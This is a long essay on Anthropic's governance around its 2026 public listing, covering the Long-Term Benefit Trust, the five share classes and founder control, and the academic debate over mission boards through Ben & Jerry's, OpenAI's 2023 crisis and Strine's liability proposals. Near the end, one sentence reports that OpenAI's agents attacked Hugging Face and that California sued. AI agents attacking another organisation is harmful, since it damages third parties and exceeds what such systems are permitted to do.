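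The majority lasted 38 days, until Kreps left on May 22, 2026, leaving three directors in the Trust's seats and three in the others. Under the 2025 charter, the chief executive gets a second vote to break a tie, unless he has a conflict of interest. If Anthropic kept that rule in 2026, Dario Amodei could have decided any question on which the two halves disagreed. The trustees still had the right to fill the empty seat, and the filing for the stock market listing that October gives them a majority of the board's authorized seats.

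### The trustees from 2023 to the listing

The first trustees were Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Jason Matheny of the research organization RAND; Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures; and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in 2026. Matheny left within months, in December 2023, to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left in April 2024 to work on AI safety for the US government.

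Their departures troubled Stein-Perlman because he considered them the Trust's two AI safety experts, and nobody replaced either of them for the rest of that year. The next trustee was Richard Fontaine, the head of the Center for a New American Security, whom Anthropic presented in 2025 as a national security expert. Anthropic has since said that the mix of trustees reflects how widely AI will affect society, including global health and international security. That mix is reasonable for a body that chooses directors and does not test models, but trustees who cannot judge a safety dispute themselves will depend on the company, or on the directors they are supposed to judge, to explain it.

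In January 2026 the trustees appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the Supreme Court of California who was then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. He had also helped lead California's working group on advanced AI models (Anthropic, 2026). Lawyers had written the Trust's terms more than two years earlier, so his expertise could affect only how the trustees use them. It might matter a good deal in a dispute over what the Trust's purpose requires, a question on which courts have given the trustees little guidance. No such dispute is known to have arisen.

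Bahl and Robinson left the same month, which again reduced the Trust to three members. In July the trustees appointed Ben Bernanke, who led the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. NDTV Profit's *Former Fed Chairman Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust* (2026) reported that the company planned to add one more trustee. At least one of the Trust's five seats had been empty since Matheny left in December 2023. When Anthropic filed for its listing in October 2026, Shah was still the chair and the only one of the five original trustees left.

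## Anthropic's share classes and board for its public listing

Anthropic's seven co-founders had no stock with extra votes until 2026, when the company prepared to sell shares to the public and created a single share that lets them decide most stockholder votes. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* attributes the plan to a wish to protect them from outside stockholders' pressure. Anthropic added the share late in drafting its registration statement. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), a deal lawyer's newsletter, compares the seven drafts that Anthropic has released. The first had no founders' share and left control with the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

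Anthropic filed the statement publicly on October 26 and amended it on November 2. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq under the ticker ANT on November 19, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) that the offering raised a record $81.3 billion. Zinner notes in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that the shares opened far above the $83 offering price but closed the next day at $88.91.

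### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of stock, while many technology companies have two, one for the public and one with extra votes for the founders.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the co-founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the general vote in total | Yes |
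| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the general vote | No |
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes most of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few matters only | No |

Classes F and T have one share each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect any vote, "regardless of how they vote".

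The Class F share has no fixed number of votes. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, its weight adjusts so that it always equals 50.1 percent of the general vote. If Google sold its Class N shares to a pension fund, for example, they would become Class A shares and start to carry votes. The Class F share would then gain weight, so the founders would keep their majority.

Anthropic has also put 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5 percent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. They were worth about $70 billion at the offering price. They carry no votes, so whoever controls the fund gains no influence over the board.

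### How the founders vote their share

The seven members of Founder LLC each have one vote on how to use the Class F share. Any four of them can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, though some decisions need a larger majority. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot direct it alone. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

If the founders don't reach a majority, the share's votes generally divide in the same proportions as the Class A votes. The Legal 500 newsletter describes it as unexpected that a company would leave its founders' disagreements to the public. Seven members choosing between two options will always produce a majority unless someone abstains, but a tie would become possible if one left.

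The co-founders also own ordinary Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists their holdings, which total about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options, or about 13 percent of the roughly 13 billion shares outstanding. Each co-founder has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity. The group would then own less than 3 percent of the company but still hold a majority of the general vote.

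### A contested election

The board has seven seats. Stockholders generally elect three directors and the Trust elects three. The Trust nominates a candidate for the seventh seat, and a committee of the board must consent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing by the blogger thezvi, calls this seat "trickier" than the rest. Most accounts credit the Trust with four of the seven seats, which is true only if the committee consents.

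Suppose an investment fund, angry that Anthropic has delayed a profitable model, nominates a rival to one of the three directors whom stockholders elect. Class A has roughly 10 billion votes, excluding the big nonvoting stakes, so the founders' share has about 10.04 billion.

| | Founders' candidate | Fund's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Class A shares owned by founders | 1.7 billion | 0 |
| All other Class A shares | 0 | 8.3 billion |
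| Class F share | 10.04 billion | 0 |
| Total | 11.74 billion | 8.3 billion |

The fund loses by 59 percent to 41 even though every outside stockholder supports it. It could win only if the founders failed to agree. The Class F votes would then follow the Class A votes, and the fund's candidate would get at least 83 percent.

The fund cannot contest the Trust's seats. Even if it won the other three, it would still face a majority it could not remove.

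Ordinary investors have also lost their own seat on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October, before the listing. Preferred stockholders, the investors from earlier funding rounds, then had their own seat, held by Yasmin Razavi, and common stockholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. In the new structure, the founders' share can decide the elections for all three seats.

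According to the same post, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan hold the Trust's seats, and a fourth seat is empty. Fried and Reiter had counted Daniela Amodei instead of Liddell. The post is more likely to be current because it relies on the charter as amended in September. It also confirms that the chief executive could still break a tie.

### Controlled-company status and the board's committees

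Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", one in which a single holder or group has more than half the voting power for directors, from some of its governance rules. Anthropic qualifies because the Trust can elect most of the board, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report. The Legal 500 newsletter instead attributes the status to the founders' share, which it says Anthropic issued just before the offering so that the exemptions would apply immediately. Anthropic's own explanation, based on the Trust, deserves more weight, although the founders' majority of the general vote would be a good fallback basis for the exemptions.

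Anthropic uses the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee that nominates directors, according to Reuters' account of the filing. Nasdaq ordinarily requires independent directors to make these nominations. If the same committee must consent to the Trust's fourth director, a founder would help decide whether the Trust gets its majority, and the founders would have some influence over the seats their share does not elect.

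The board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House. If the LessWrong list is right, both hold Trust seats, so the trustees could remove a member who neglected safety. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees cannot manage the company or set its strategy. They cannot stop a release themselves, though they can choose a director who would.

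In thezvi's view, the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its newest trustee, the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, joined in October. His appointment partly answers this criticism because he advises the government on national security and should be able to follow a technical argument, but AI is not his field.

### When the founders leave

The founders' share has no expiry date. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, Anthropic takes the share back without payment after a further 450 days, about a year and a half in all. Until then, a shrinking group of founders could keep the majority of the vote. If three founders remained and the ordinary majority rule still applied, two people could direct 50.1 percent of the vote.

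Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel objected to arrangements of this kind in a 2017 article, *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*. They accepted that a founder's control may benefit a young company, but argued that the benefit tends to fade as the founder ages and the business changes, while the harm grows as the founder sells shares and has less to lose from bad decisions. Because founders will want to keep control even then, Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that it expire after a fixed period unless the other stockholders vote to extend it.

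The research that *Lichtenberg* cites looks more favorable to founders. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, studied technology companies that have listed since 1980. In the three years after listing, those with several classes of stock did about 19 percentage points better than comparable stocks, and those with one class did 2.4 points worse. These figures don't contradict Bebchuk and Kastiel, who would expect founders to be most useful in those early years. The gap may also arise because investors accept weak voting rights only from companies they already expect to do well.

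Anthropic's founders fit the article's warning especially well because they plan to give most of their equity away. They could respond that a smaller financial stake is an advantage in people who are supposed to put a mission ahead of profit. Bebchuk and Kastiel were concerned with protecting investors' money, while the founders' share exists partly so that investors' money does not always come first. That response addresses conflicts between profit and safety, but not the risk that a founder becomes bad at the job. A time limit with a vote on extension would have addressed both. No known document links the share's terms to Bebchuk and Kastiel's article.

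Once the share is gone, Class A holders will elect the three stockholder directors themselves, and the board will become staggered. Directors will serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size, with one group up for election each year. Most large American companies have abandoned this system and now elect every director annually.

A staggered board mainly obstructs hostile bidders. Under § 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, stockholders can remove directors on such a board only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise, so a bidder who buys a majority of the stock may have to win two annual elections to get a majority of the seats. In a 2002 *Stanford Law Review* article, Lucian Bebchuk, John Coates and Guhan Subramanian found that no hostile bidder in their late-1990s sample had won that way against a properly staggered board. They thought the delay cost stockholders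 money. Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe disagreed in 2017, reporting that companies tended to gain value after staggering their boards, particularly where research and long-term relationships mattered.

Anthropic does a great deal of research, so the later study gives its plan some support. But staggering adds little protection while the Trust exists, because a bidder who replaced all three stockholder directors over three years would still be in the minority. Staggering would matter much more if the Trust had also lost its own share, because all seven seats could then be open to the bidder.

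### Changing the Trust against its will

The failsafe seems to have survived the listing in a different form. The charter as amended in September contained no such rule. According to loops, the charter allowed the Trust's share to become ordinary stock only if the Trust and large majorities of several classes of stockholders agreed. The power to override the trustees must therefore have been in the unpublished Trust Agreement.

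The earlier rules could not have continued unchanged, because one of the two tests in the 2024 charter counted the votes of preferred stock, and after the listing every class is common stock.

According to thezvi, the founders can overrule the Trust under the new arrangement if the employees join them. Class F would supply the founders' half of that vote and Class E the employees' half. An employee's Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares the employee has pledged to charity. An engineer who has pledged 20,000 shares would have about twice as many votes as one who has pledged 10,000, and a colleague who has pledged nothing would have almost none.

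On this account, the new failsafe removes outside investors from a decision that used to need them. The table compares the failsafe with the other test in the 2024 charter, which since November 2025 had required 85 percent of all votes except the Trust's own. The table uses the same 10 billion Class A votes as before and calculates the old test with and without the founders' new share.

| Who wants to change the Trust | Old test, counting Class F | Old test, Class A only | Founders and employees together |
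|---|---|---|---|
| Every Class A holder except the founders | 41 percent, fails | 83 percent, fails | Fails |
| The founders alone | 59 percent, fails | 17 percent, fails | Fails |
| The founders and three-quarters of other Class A holders | 90 percent, passes | 79 percent, fails | Depends on the employees |
| The founders and the employees holding most Class E votes | Depends on other holders | Depends on other holders | Probably passes |

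The 83 percent in the first row is close to the 85 percent threshold and rests on a rough share count. With more than about 11.3 billion Class A shares, outside investors could have reached the threshold without the founders. The new arrangement removes that possibility. The last row is less certain, because employees may need more than a simple majority.

After the change, trustees no longer need to fear investors who want faster releases, unless the founders want them too. They have more reason to fear the founders, who run the company the Trust is meant to restrain. The employees are then the only other check on the founders. In 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees, who had no vote, sided with their chief executive against the board. Anthropic's employees would have a vote, but they work for the founders who would be seeking it.

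Employees' charity pledges may make them more independent than that suggests. An employee who has promised shares to a malaria charity gains less personally when the share price rises, though the charity still gains. Popular AI describes Class E as carrying a vote on certain protections, and a group of employees who trusted the trustees could use that vote to block the founders.

### Reasons and reactions

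Anthropic told investors that its co-founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It said its plans for the eventual loss of the special shares were meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". It acknowledged that the structure could obstruct a merger or tender offer that other stockholders might welcome, and that the interests of the Trust and the founders may differ from those of other stockholders.

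Anthropic's founders had reason to secure control before selling any shares to the public. According to the Legal 500 newsletter, Cloudflare's founders face a suit in Delaware's Court of Chancery because they tried to add similar control seven years after their company listed. Stockholders have also challenged a plan to preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta. Investors who bought Anthropic's shares with the 50.1 percent disclosed on the prospectus cover will find it harder to claim that anyone took control from them. Wilson Sonsini, whose lawyers had helped design the Trust, handled the filing for Anthropic.

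Gadinis (2026) argued in *Berkeley Law professor*, an article for *Fortune*, that "Anthropic's mission needs machinery". Roberto Tallarita discussed Anthropic's filing as an experiment in corporate governance with Kevin Frazier on a podcast, *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure, November 10*. Tallarita and Bebchuk had earlier argued that promises to stakeholders are weak because stockholders have the power to elect directors. Anthropic has removed most of that power, so his remaining objection would have to concern how directors are paid or whether the founders and trustees want to give up profit.

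*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) proposed that investors check whether the authority to pause a release would remain if the company missed a revenue target. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure" and would take as long as it needed to be confident its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The filing is more guarded. In thezvi's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but will slow the development of frontier AI only if its rivals do too. The two positions are compatible if Amodei meant delaying a particular model until its tests are done.

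Business pressure can also come from people who have no vote. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease computing and other infrastructure at about $895 billion, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Anthropic must pay much of this whether or not it uses the computers, so a long pause would reduce its revenue but not those payments. Broadcom supplies equipment, has offered to finance the payments for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock. For now the pressure is manageable, because Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and expected to net about $117 billion more from the share sales.

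## The scholarly dispute over mission boards that can overrule investors

Anthropic's trustees and the directors of the OpenAI Foundation have power over companies that investors paid to build, and they choose their own successors. Fried and Reiter call people in this position mission guardians. Most scholarly critics expect guardians to give way to investors, founders and staff. Fried and Reiter accept that this may happen, but argue that guardians may also overreach and harm both investors and the mission.

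### Why guardians might do too little

Roberto Tallarita stated the first criticism in the *Harvard Business Review* in December 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI's board reinstated Altman. He argued that even creative structures "will struggle to tame the profit motive" when a company needs so much cash. Directors may be free to refuse investors, but they will want more money from them later.

As Fried and Reiter summarize it, Gad Weiss's working paper *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2025) identifies three groups that can apply this pressure. Venture capital funds often pay in stages and can press for speed before the next payment. If a fund promises a laboratory $2 billion now and $8 billion once its next model is on sale, the directors may still delay the model for safety testing, but the laboratory goes without the $8 billion until they release it. Big technology companies with influence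 over a startup can likewise push their own interests, and a founder whom the company cannot replace can block a safety measure he dislikes.

The *Harvard Law Review* note *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) focuses on employees paid in stock, whom it calls "superstakeholders" and expects to care more about profit than about the mission. An engineer with $5 million in shares has much the same interest in a quick release as an investor with the same stake, and she can also resign and take her skills to a rival. The note concludes that a drift toward profit may be inevitable. Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir take a similar view in *GenAI Models and the Hybrid Governance Trap*, forthcoming in a Cornell law journal. They write that directors appointed to serve the public usually have no backing from stockholders or money, which leaves their influence "largely symbolic".

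The remedy for pressure on a mission board depends on whether the pressure comes from investors or employees. Anthropic gave Amazon and Google nonvoting stock, which limits what those investors can do in an election but does not address pressure from employees who can leave.

OpenAI's history mostly supports these critics. Its staff defeated the board in 2023, and investors who could reportedly reclaim billions of dollars helped end the profit caps in 2025. Anthropic has made some concessions too. Fried and Reiter cite a *Wall Street Journal* report from February 2026 that the company would no longer pause work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had released one as good.

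The criticism is hard to test, though, because a board that never opposes investors may be captured or may simply agree with them. The clearest evidence of independence would be a decision that cost the company money. The closest example is two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested, according to Kolter's testimony. They suggest the committee is more than symbolic, though how strongly depends on their length, which is not public.

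### Why they might do too much

Ordinary directors answer to stockholders and usually own stock themselves. Fried and Reiter call guardians "agents without principals" and point out that they lack both checks. Investors cannot remove guardians, and nobody can pay them a bonus for benefiting humanity, because that benefit has no measure comparable to a share price.

The other critics infer that guardians will favor profit, while Fried and Reiter infer only that nothing reliably guides guardians' decisions. Guardians may drift toward profit, or they may pursue their own mistaken idea of the mission at great expense. Fried and Reiter call the worst case "double trouble", in which guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. They name the danger Ben & Jerry's risk, after the ice cream company where they think it first happened.

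### Ben & Jerry's from 2000 to 2026

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield started Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in the late 1970s and made progressive politics part of the brand. By 1999 its shares had lost about half their value, which attracted buyers. Unilever bought the company in 2000 for $43.60 a share. A group that Cohen helped lead had offered $38.

To get the deal, Unilever agreed to an unusual board of 11 directors. It filled two seats, and the other nine directors chose their own successors, whom Unilever promised to elect. Unilever appointed the chief executive and had "primary responsibility" for finance and operations, while the board had "primary responsibility" for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Van den Hoek (2025) points out in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, a student note in an NYU law journal, that the contract did not say how to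 settle conflicts between these responsibilities.

For twenty years the two sides kept their disagreements private. In 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors later said in court papers that they had objected on behalf of the local economy and that Unilever had dropped the plan.

The peace ended with a dispute about Israel, where the businessman Avi Zinger had made and sold the ice cream under licence since the late 1980s. He also sold it in territory Israel has controlled since 1967. In July 2020 the board, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, told management to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. The company took that territory out of Zinger's licence, but he kept selling there. Israeli law forbids a business to refuse customers because of where they live, so in practice the company could not end sales in the settlements without also ending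 them in Israel.

On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022. The announcement also said the company would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive had added that sentence against the board's wishes, and the board publicly disowned it the same day.

At least half a dozen American states with laws against investing in companies that boycott Israel ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities. New York's fund alone held $111 million of Unilever stock. Zinger sued, and so did others in both countries. In June 2022 Unilever settled with Zinger by giving him full ownership of the business in Israel and the disputed territory, including the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones. He no longer needed the company's consent to continue, as he had when he was a licensee.

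The board sued Unilever to stop the transfer. A federal judge refused an injunction that August because the harm was too speculative, and the parties settled in December. Unilever agreed to give $5 million to human rights and humanitarian groups that Mittal would select, subject to Unilever's reasonable consent, and to buy almonds from a Palestinian collective. It later fixed the almond payments at $2 million a year for at least ten years. The two sides then disagreed over the settlement. An arbitrator held in March 2024 that Unilever had reasonably rejected Mittal's first choice of recipients, and the board sued again that November.

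In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands into a new listed group, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new owner limited directors to nine years, counting time already served, which removed Mittal and two colleagues. The other independent directors resigned rather than sign its code of conduct. Several of them are now contesting the changes in court.

### How much the ice cream case proves

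Fried and Reiter see two harms. Unilever's investors lost billions, and Zinger can keep selling the ice cream in the settlements for as long as he likes. The second point is strong, because the directors' announcement led to a worse result, by their own standards, than if they had done nothing. They did get Unilever to promise $2 million a year for Palestinian farmers, which is more than a boycott would have paid the farmers, but the board says Unilever has not kept that promise.

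The investors' losses are harder to attribute to the board. Fried and Reiter give almost $10 billion of lost market value over a very short period, when Unilever was worth about $150 billion. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same days, and the news story they cite attributes the fall to rising commodity prices. Gioino's 2026 *Fortune* report, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives $20 billion to $26 billion over several months, a longer period in which more causes could have contributed. By her figures, the states sold nearly $1 billion of holdings, less than 1 percent of the company. Fried and Reiter also count the departure of Unilever's chief executive, but the Reuters headline they cite connects it with a failed deal involving the drug maker GSK and the arrival of an activist investor.

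They also argue that the directors exceeded their authority, because the mission in the contract covered subjects such as sustainable farming, philanthropy and growth hormones, and had to be nonpartisan. Van den Hoek quotes a broader mission statement from the merger documents, which also committed the company to "seek and support nonviolent ways to achieve peace and justice". A director could honestly have thought that this covered the West Bank. The parties settled in 2022, before any court had decided the question.

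Van den Hoek argues that the board had too little power. Unilever kept electing directors who were suing it, but got around nearly every promise about what those directors could decide. She concludes that board seats are a more durable protection than policy promises. Magnum imposed term limits after she wrote, which makes the seats look less durable too, unless the former directors win.

She and Fried and Reiter agree on most of the events, which fit both readings. The board could announce a boycott but not carry it out, whereas a stronger board might have carried it out and a weaker one could not have announced it. The damage seems to have come largely from dividing authority along a vague line without naming anyone to decide which side a dispute fell on. That should worry OpenAI, whose directors must ignore profit on "safety and security" issues and weigh it on everything else. By Fried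 and Reiter's account, the states' agreements count every action and decision of the safety committee's members as a safety and security issue. This makes the line clearer but lets the committee decide where it falls.

Fried discloses that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes the paper discusses, but he doesn't name the dispute or the side that hired him. Much of the paper's account of the Israel decision comes from Unilever's court filings, so its descriptions of the directors' motives are best read as one party's case.

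### OpenAI in 2023

Fried and Reiter's second case is OpenAI's dismissal of Altman. They think the directors acted at least partly out of concern for safety and risked wiping out the investors. In their view, the dismissal left the company less safe, because Altman returned while most of the directors left, and Sutskever and Murati, whom they count among the more safety-minded leaders, eventually left too.

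The investors' side of this is about danger and not loss, since OpenAI's value rose roughly tenfold in the next three years.

Defenders of mission boards dispute Fried and Reiter's account of the directors' motives. Toner says the issue was supervision, not speed. On her account, the board still failed, since it did not get a chief executive of its choosing, but its decision looks much more like what ordinary directors do when they believe an executive has misled them. Murati is also an awkward example for Fried and Reiter, who count her departure against the board. She signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so the board did not speak for everyone whose departure they hold against it. Fried and Reiter accept that the directors may have had other reasons, perhaps just dislike, but think the result was the same.

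They doubt that directors who answered to investors would have caused either crisis. That is probably right about OpenAI, because Microsoft would hardly have voted for a dismissal it learned of minutes in advance. But it is less useful as advice, because directors who answered to Microsoft would also have been less likely to act if safety had really required it.

The same five days are the best evidence for the opposite criticism, that mission boards are too weak. OpenAI's board had every legal power it needed and still lost to employees with shares to sell. The remedy for a board that is too weak is to make it harder to defeat, for instance by giving it its own staff and a way to keep the company running through a walkout, while the remedy for one that is too strong is to let investors remove its directors. Fried and Reiter's evidence doesn't settle which remedy OpenAI needed.

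They expect no repeat soon. OpenAI has new directors, and its rivals have caught up, so holding back one company's research would do less good. Engineers could also take any abandoned project elsewhere. They think the directors are more likely to favor profit over the mission in the near term, but they worry about those directors' successors. Nobody who chose the Ben & Jerry's board in 2000 imagined that it would clash with Unilever over the Middle East.

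Fried told Gioino that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list its shares at a good price, the company might ask the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreements. He added that Altman seemed "quite effective at getting what he wants". The guardians would do too little in that scenario, although Fried is the leading author of the argument that they may do too much.

### Hershey and Novo Nordisk

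Charities and foundations have controlled large companies for decades without crises of this kind, which looks like a good reply to Fried and Reiter. A school trust holds about 80 percent of the votes at Hershey, and a foundation appoints most of the directors at Novo Nordisk, the Danish maker of diabetes drugs. In both cases the people in charge choose their own successors, as they do at OpenAI.

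Fried and Reiter answer that these guardians want what investors want. Hershey's trustees need dividends to run the school, and would breach their duty if they chose directors who gave up profit for some other cause. Novo Nordisk's foundation gives money to medical research and humanitarian work, so it needs the company to keep earning. The foundation's other aim, giving the company a stable base, requires only that it keep control. But OpenAI's mission may require the directors to give up profit.

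| Company | Guardians' power | Does the mission depend on profit? | Could investors remove the guardians? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's under Unilever | Social mission, brand and charitable giving | Disputed | No |
| OpenAI since 2025 | Choose every director, can block some decisions | Partly | No |
| Anthropic before its listing | Choose most directors | No | Yes, by a supermajority |
| Hershey | Choose every director | Yes | No |
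| Novo Nordisk | Choose most directors | Yes | No |

The distinction is a good one, but it is a matter of degree. Hershey's trustees have opposed what investors wanted too, as Klick and Sitkoff showed in their study of the sale that Pennsylvania officials stopped, and Fried and Reiter concede that the interests of trustees and investors do not match completely. OpenAI has also become somewhat more like Hershey, since its Foundation owned about a quarter of the company when the restructuring closed. If its directors hold back a model and the company loses $10 billion in value, the Foundation has roughly $2.5 billion less to give away. Anthropic's trustees would lose nothing, because their stock carries no claim on profits.

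Conversely, Ben & Jerry's may not fit Fried and Reiter's definition. They say that everyone understood from the start that their three companies' missions conflicted sharply with investors' interests. Yet van den Hoek quotes a Unilever executive who said just after the purchase that much of the brand's success came from its "connections to basic human values". Unilever seems to have thought that the mission helped sell ice cream. If so, Ben & Jerry's started out closer to Novo Nordisk, and the conflict developed later. Reclassifying it would leave Fried and Reiter with two companies that fit their definition, only one of which has had a crisis.

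Even a sample of all three can show that something is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens. Fried and Reiter make only a modest claim. They note that the only two companies whose investors could not remove the guardians both had public meltdowns, and they predict that few others will choose the arrangement. Sutskever and Murati, who saw it fail at OpenAI, did not adopt it at the companies they founded.

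### Who holds Anthropic's failsafe

Fried and Reiter regard Anthropic's design as the better one because of its failsafe. They expect the failsafe to work mainly by deterrence, since trustees who know that investors can remove them will not push the mission much further than investors will tolerate. They also think investors would hesitate to use that power if humanity were really at risk, partly because the public and the government would be watching. Fried told Gioino that guardians in this position can "push things in a certain direction" but can't go too far.

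The argument relies on investors noticing a real danger and then voting against their own returns, or at least abstaining. That is a demanding assumption, and Fried and Reiter admit that the failsafe makes it more likely that trustees will do too little. They do not claim to know the best balance for society. In a footnote, they say only that they hope OpenAI's guardians will be "just right".

They wrote in May 2026, before the listing. On thezvi's reading, the listing moved the failsafe from outside investors to the founders and employees. If that is right, Gioino's headline about a mission that Wall Street can veto is out of date, and the trustees are almost as safe from investors as the Ben & Jerry's directors were. The founders own a good deal of stock and would presumably act against trustees who endangered the company, but that protects investors only when the founders agree with them.

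The risk that Fried and Reiter describe did not prevent Anthropic's record share sale. Investors may have judged the risk small or thought the company's growth justified it.

### The case for guardians

Ben & Jerry's also served as a model for Caley Petrucci and Guhan Subramanian in *Stakeholder Amnesia in M&A Deals* (2024), which van den Hoek discusses at length. They argue that Twitter's board missed an opportunity when it sold the company to Musk. The board could have insisted on giving a panel of experts, who would choose their own successors, control over the rules on what users may post. Twitter would have written those rules into its articles of incorporation and given users the right to sue over them.

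That last feature addresses part of Fried and Reiter's complaint, because it makes guardians accountable to the people they are supposed to protect without handing control back to investors. Neither AI company has gone that far. At OpenAI, the attorneys general come closest to the role of holding guardians accountable. At Anthropic, the Trust's terms give that role to the company and some of its stockholders.

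Van den Hoek doubts that such a panel would have held out against a determined owner. When Rupert Murdoch bought the *Times* of London, he promised to leave the choice of editors to outside directors, but commentators say he often got around them. The first criticism therefore seems to apply to newspapers too, and the example suggests that guardians have a weaker record, without suggesting that they are dangerous.

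Cohen and Greenfield say their company's turmoil was worth it, and cite internal figures showing that the brand grew faster than Unilever's other ice cream in three of five years. They are not neutral, but the figures are evidence against the idea that the mission board was ruining the business. Unilever had another reason to leave ice cream, which earned less than half the profit margin of its other products. Politics probably also played a part. The *Financial Times* reported that the brand's stance on Israel was one obstacle to selling the division to private investors.

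Two former OpenAI directors drew a different lesson from the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman. In May 2024 Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had been among the few people with the legal power to make self-government work, argued in *The Economist* that AI companies must not govern themselves.

### Strine's case for outside rules

Leo Strine, the former chief justice of Delaware, reached a similar conclusion from the history of tobacco, asbestos, opioids and leaded gasoline. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) warns against trusting a technology's developers to look after the public. He also rejects the theory that stockholders profit only after a company has met its obligations to everyone else. Stockholders in those industries often made back more than they invested, while the people harmed never received full compensation.

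He compares business to a soccer match with a weak referee, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half. A careful company among careless rivals faces the same pressure. Fried and Reiter similarly argue that companies without guardians will rush to take up whatever profitable work a guarded company abandons. A law that applies to every company avoids this problem, at least inside the country that passes it.

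Strine's main proposal is strict liability, under which a company that harms someone with AI must pay even if nobody can prove that it was careless. If a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan, for example, the applicant could not realistically show what went wrong, and Strine thinks she shouldn't have to. Later, when reliable evidence exists, a company might escape liability by proving that its system is safer than human judgment. He would also extend liability up the chain of ownership until it reaches an entity with enough money and human beings in charge, and if necessary to that entity's individual investors.

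This would shrink the conflict at the center of Fried and Reiter's paper, though Strine doesn't present it that way. If a reckless release could cost a company $5 billion in damages, its stockholders would have their own reason to want six more weeks of testing, and guardians would less often need to overrule them. It would work less well for the harms that worry AI companies' founders most. No company could pay for a catastrophe, and after a bad enough one there might be no court to order payment. The justification for mission boards is strongest for these harms, because they have to be prevented in advance.

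Strine's plan also needs legislators, and he explains why they may not act. American companies can spend their stockholders' money on politics, and he says technology companies use it to weaken regulation. He would require a supermajority of stockholders to approve any political spending and would ban company gifts to partisan committees, but legislators would have to pass those reforms too.

Inside companies, he wants less emphasis on directors' independence and more on their knowledge of the business. He recommends a board committee for the main risks of the company's industry, separate from the audit committee, and wants directors to see for themselves how the company's AI works. OpenAI's safety committee under Kolter, a computer scientist, fits that advice fairly well. Anthropic's safety and risk committee fits it less well, because its two members at the time of the filing were a drug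 company's chief executive and a former White House official.

Strine is of counsel at Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, the firm of OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt. This connection does not seem to have softened his proposals, since strict liability would be expensive for OpenAI. Later events give his view some support. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, California sued under laws that apply to any company, although it also had a special agreement about OpenAI's mission.

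### Whether the companies took notice

Some of the people involved knew Fried and Reiter's argument. In their acknowledgements, Fried and Reiter thank four of them for comments: John Morley and Noah Feldman, who worked on Anthropic's Trust; Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the 2023 crisis; and Tyler Whitmer, one of the main writers of the open letter to the attorneys general. Commenting on a draft does not mean agreeing with it, and none of the four is known to have changed anything at either company because of it.

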